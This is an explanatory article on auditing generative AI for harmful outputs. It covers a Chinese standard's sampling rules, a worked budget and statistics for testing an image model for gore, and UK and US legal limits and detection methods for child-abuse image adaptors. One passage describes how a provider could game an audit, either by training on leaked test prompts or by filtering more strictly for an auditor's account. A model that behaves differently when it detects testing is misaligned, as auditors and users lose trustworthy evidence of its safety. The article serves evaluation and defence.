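An official Chinese standard sets both a pass mark and a sample size for public services that generate text, images, audio or video. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's unprocessed outputs to be free of 31 types of risk, from inciting separatism to infringing copyright.

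An appendix of reference methods describes the test. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 types of risk and at least 20 for each of the others. Human reviewers then test at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software tests at least 1,000. A separate test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer, so a provider can't pass by making it refuse everything.

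The pass mark makes no allowance for chance. A model that fails exactly 10% of the time passes a 1,000-question test about half the time, and a model that just passes could have a true failure rate of nearly 12%. The bank consists of questions about known risks, so the 10% doesn't describe how often a model fails in ordinary use. Even with no failures, neither a 1,000-question test nor any of the eight benchmarks that Kaur examined can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

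The test shows very little about individual types of risk. If a type has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, about 25 will appear in the sample, and if the model fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for that type is 11%. For a type with 20 questions in the bank, the bound is 26%. A model could fail all 25 sampled questions of one type and still be allowed 75 failures on the others. Bounding the failure rate for each of the 31 types at 1 in 1,000, with separate questions for each type, would take about 93,000 outputs.

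### Spending $20,000

The auditor of the illustration app divides the money between making and judging images, which costs 6.745 cents per image, and human review, which costs 5 cents per look.

| Item | Images | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule, building the test and checking the judge | – | $5,000 |
| Random sample of all prompts | 40,000 | $2,698 |
| Extra violent-themed prompts | 18,000 | $1,214 |
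| Extra children's stories | 34,900 | $2,354 |
| Adversarial search | 20,000 | $1,349 |
| Human review, about 22,400 looks | – | $1,119 |
| Reserve for a complete retest | 92,900 | $6,266 |
| Total | | $20,000 |

The random sample should contain about 37,600 ordinary prompts, 2,000 violent-themed ones and 400 for children's stories. The extra images bring the violent-themed group to 20,000 and the children's story group to 35,300. The auditor draws prompts at random from last month's logs, uses each once and gives every image a new seed.

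Children's stories get 35,300 images instead of 30,000 in case the judge catches only 85% of failures. The extra 5,300 images cost about $360, while having people look at all 30,000 would cost $1,500.

This plan can easily reject a good model. If the guessed failure rates are right and the judge catches 90% of failures, the model has a little over an 80% chance of meeting the overall limit and a 73% chance of showing no failures in children's stories. It would pass both tests only about 60% of the time. Allowing one failure in children's stories would raise the 73% to about 91% and cost another $1,400 per round. The company decides against allowing one because it would want any gory picture in a children's story repaired anyway.

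The search comes first and uses 15,000 of its 20,000 images. People review a random 10,000 of these, whether or not the judge flagged them, and find 200 gory images. The judge had flagged 180 of those, so its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with an interval from 85% to 94%. None of these images count towards the failure rate.

In the main test, people confirm three gory pictures among the children's stories, all from fairy tales about wolves. The model therefore fails, and its provider supplies a corrected version, which needs the complete retest. (If the company had only put a filter on children's stories, it could have retested that group alone for about $2,400.)

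The auditor spends the last 5,000 search images on new prompts about wolves and finds no failures. Allowing for missed failures, this puts the failure rate on such prompts below about 7 in 10,000. The complete retest, with newly drawn prompts, gives these results:

| Group | Images | Confirmed failures | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 37,600 | 4 | 0.94 × 4/37,600 = 1 in 10,000 |
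| Fights, wars and accidents | 20,000 | 160 | 0.05 × 160/20,000 = 4 in 10,000 |
| Children's stories | 35,300 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 5 in 10,000. Without the weights, 164 failures in 92,900 images would give 18 in 10,000.

The judge might miss more of the corrected model's failures than it did of the old one's, so people also check 5,000 unflagged images from the violent-themed group in each round. In the second round they find four missed failures, which suggests that the judge missed about 16 of the group's roughly 176 failures. Its sensitivity is still about 90%, and dividing by this figure raises the estimated overall rate to 5.6 in 10,000.

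The auditor calculates an upper bound for each of the three groups, using a third of the 5% error for each, then weights the bounds by use and adds them. The total is 7.5 in 10,000, or 8.8 in 10,000 if the judge catches only 85% of failures. With the same allowance for missed failures, the bound for children's stories is just under 1 in 10,000. The model is within both limits.

### What the auditor can say

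The auditor can say with 95% confidence that this version of the model produces unrequested gore in fewer than 1 in 1,000 images on prompts like last month's. For children's stories, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The 95% confidence accounts for sampling error but assumes the 85% sensitivity is correct.

A model that passes is still expected to make about 560 gory images a month. The auditor also can't conclude that the model is safe against people who try to provoke gore, that it avoids nudity, or that any particular prompt is harmless.

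The retest also weakens the evidence slightly. If the model were exactly at the limit for children's stories and the correction had done nothing, it would have had a nearly 10% chance of passing one of the two rounds. After three attempts, the chance would be 14%. Readers of an audit can only allow for this if it includes the failed rounds. They also need:

- the rule for failures, the limits and the permitted errors, with the date on which the auditor fixed them
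- the model version, settings, filters and dates of testing
- the source of the prompts, each group's share of use, and the number of prompts and outputs in each group
- the confirmed failures in each group, before and after weighting
- the judge's error rates and the images used to measure them
- the stopping rule, and what happened to blocked requests and errors
- the search method, its budget and its findings, separate from the failure rate
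- the auditor's access to the model, who paid, and whether the developer could have seen the prompts

### Access, updates and leaked prompts

An auditor without access to the model's weights or output probabilities is mostly limited to reweighting prompts, as in the worked example, and a larger budget doesn't provide that access.

Better access to a model doesn't always reduce the number of queries by much. Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared fairness audits that used only a classifier's yes-or-no decisions with audits that also used its scores. The scores greatly reduced the number of queries in some audits but helped little when the difference between groups was close to the tolerance. The audits with scores also tested something slightly different, because two groups can have equal average scores but unequal approval rates. An image auditor who measured a classifier's average gore score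 instead of counting confirmed failures would have the same problem.

Testing is a recurring cost because models are updated. The Chinese standard requires providers to repeat their safety assessment after important updates. If a provider released a new version every month, the illustration company would spend about $75,000 a year on retests at $6,266 each.

Developers who know the test prompts can raise their score without improving the model much. The Chinese standard suggests that providers use the same bank of test questions both to improve a model and to retest it. This helps development, but a good score afterwards may not carry over to other questions. The standard also calls for updating its main test bank at least once a month.

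Keeping prompts secret is difficult when testing through an API, because the provider receives every one. After the first round, the provider could train the model on the prompts about wolves, or recognise the auditor's account and apply stricter filters to it. Writing new prompts for each round prevents the training problem. Using ordinary customer accounts helps with the filtering problem, if the provider's terms allow it.

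### Images that are illegal to make

For child sexual abuse images, the usual method of generating outputs and counting failures can be a crime. A random test can also produce such an image from an innocent prompt, so an auditor needs legal advice and a reporting procedure before starting.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could make such images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. The same applied to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

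Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows a minister to create a defence for authorised testers. It covers tests of whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, and of whether anyone could use it to do so. A tester is protected only after the minister has made regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorised that tester. The regulations can set fees and conditions, and can make breaking the conditions an offence. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

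Section 72 creates a separate offence for England and Wales of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It was not yet in force in the version of the Act published on 25 August 2026. An auditor might need to possess such a generator to examine it, and the testing defence can cover this offence too.

In the United States, even attempting to generate these images is unlawful whatever the purpose, according to Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*. They developed a way to inspect a model without producing any images. It applies to LoRA adaptors, small files of weight changes that specialise an open image model in a subject or style. Websites host very large numbers of them, and offenders have made adaptors that target particular children. The method, Gaussian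 probing, has four steps:

1. Fill many grids with random noise, as for ordinary images, but without a prompt.
2. Run the model with the adaptor on each grid and record the activity of an internal layer at every denoising step.
3. Average the recordings over steps and grids to get one list of numbers for the adaptor, and never decode a grid into pixels.
4. Give the list to a classifier that has learned from adaptors whose training material is known.

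In a controlled test, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adaptors on harmless images and 1,000 on adult pornography, and used 1,024 noise grids for each. They also tested the method on adaptors trained on image collections the classifier had not seen, to check whether it recognised content rather than particular collections. A simpler method based on compressed weights did better on some models, but they attribute this to traces of the training collection. They also tested adaptors for child sexual abuse images, which they accessed through authorised organisations.

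WebWire's July 2026 press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reports that the method identified these adaptors with 100% accuracy. The strength of that evidence depends on how many adaptors were tested. For example, a method that misses nearly one in ten could still get a perfect score on 30 adaptors.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a method that can recover the subject of an adaptor's training images without running the model. The method extracts the main direction of each weight change in the adaptor, combines these directions into a signature, and recovers the subject from that signature.

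Both methods need the adaptor's weights, so they suit websites that host open models but not auditors who have only API access. Gaussian probing is meant to detect adaptors trained directly on abuse images, and Suriyakumar and colleagues note that this leaves out harmful abilities that arise from combining adaptors or merging models. The method also doesn't estimate failure rates, such as how often a general image generator would produce an illegal image from an innocent prompt.
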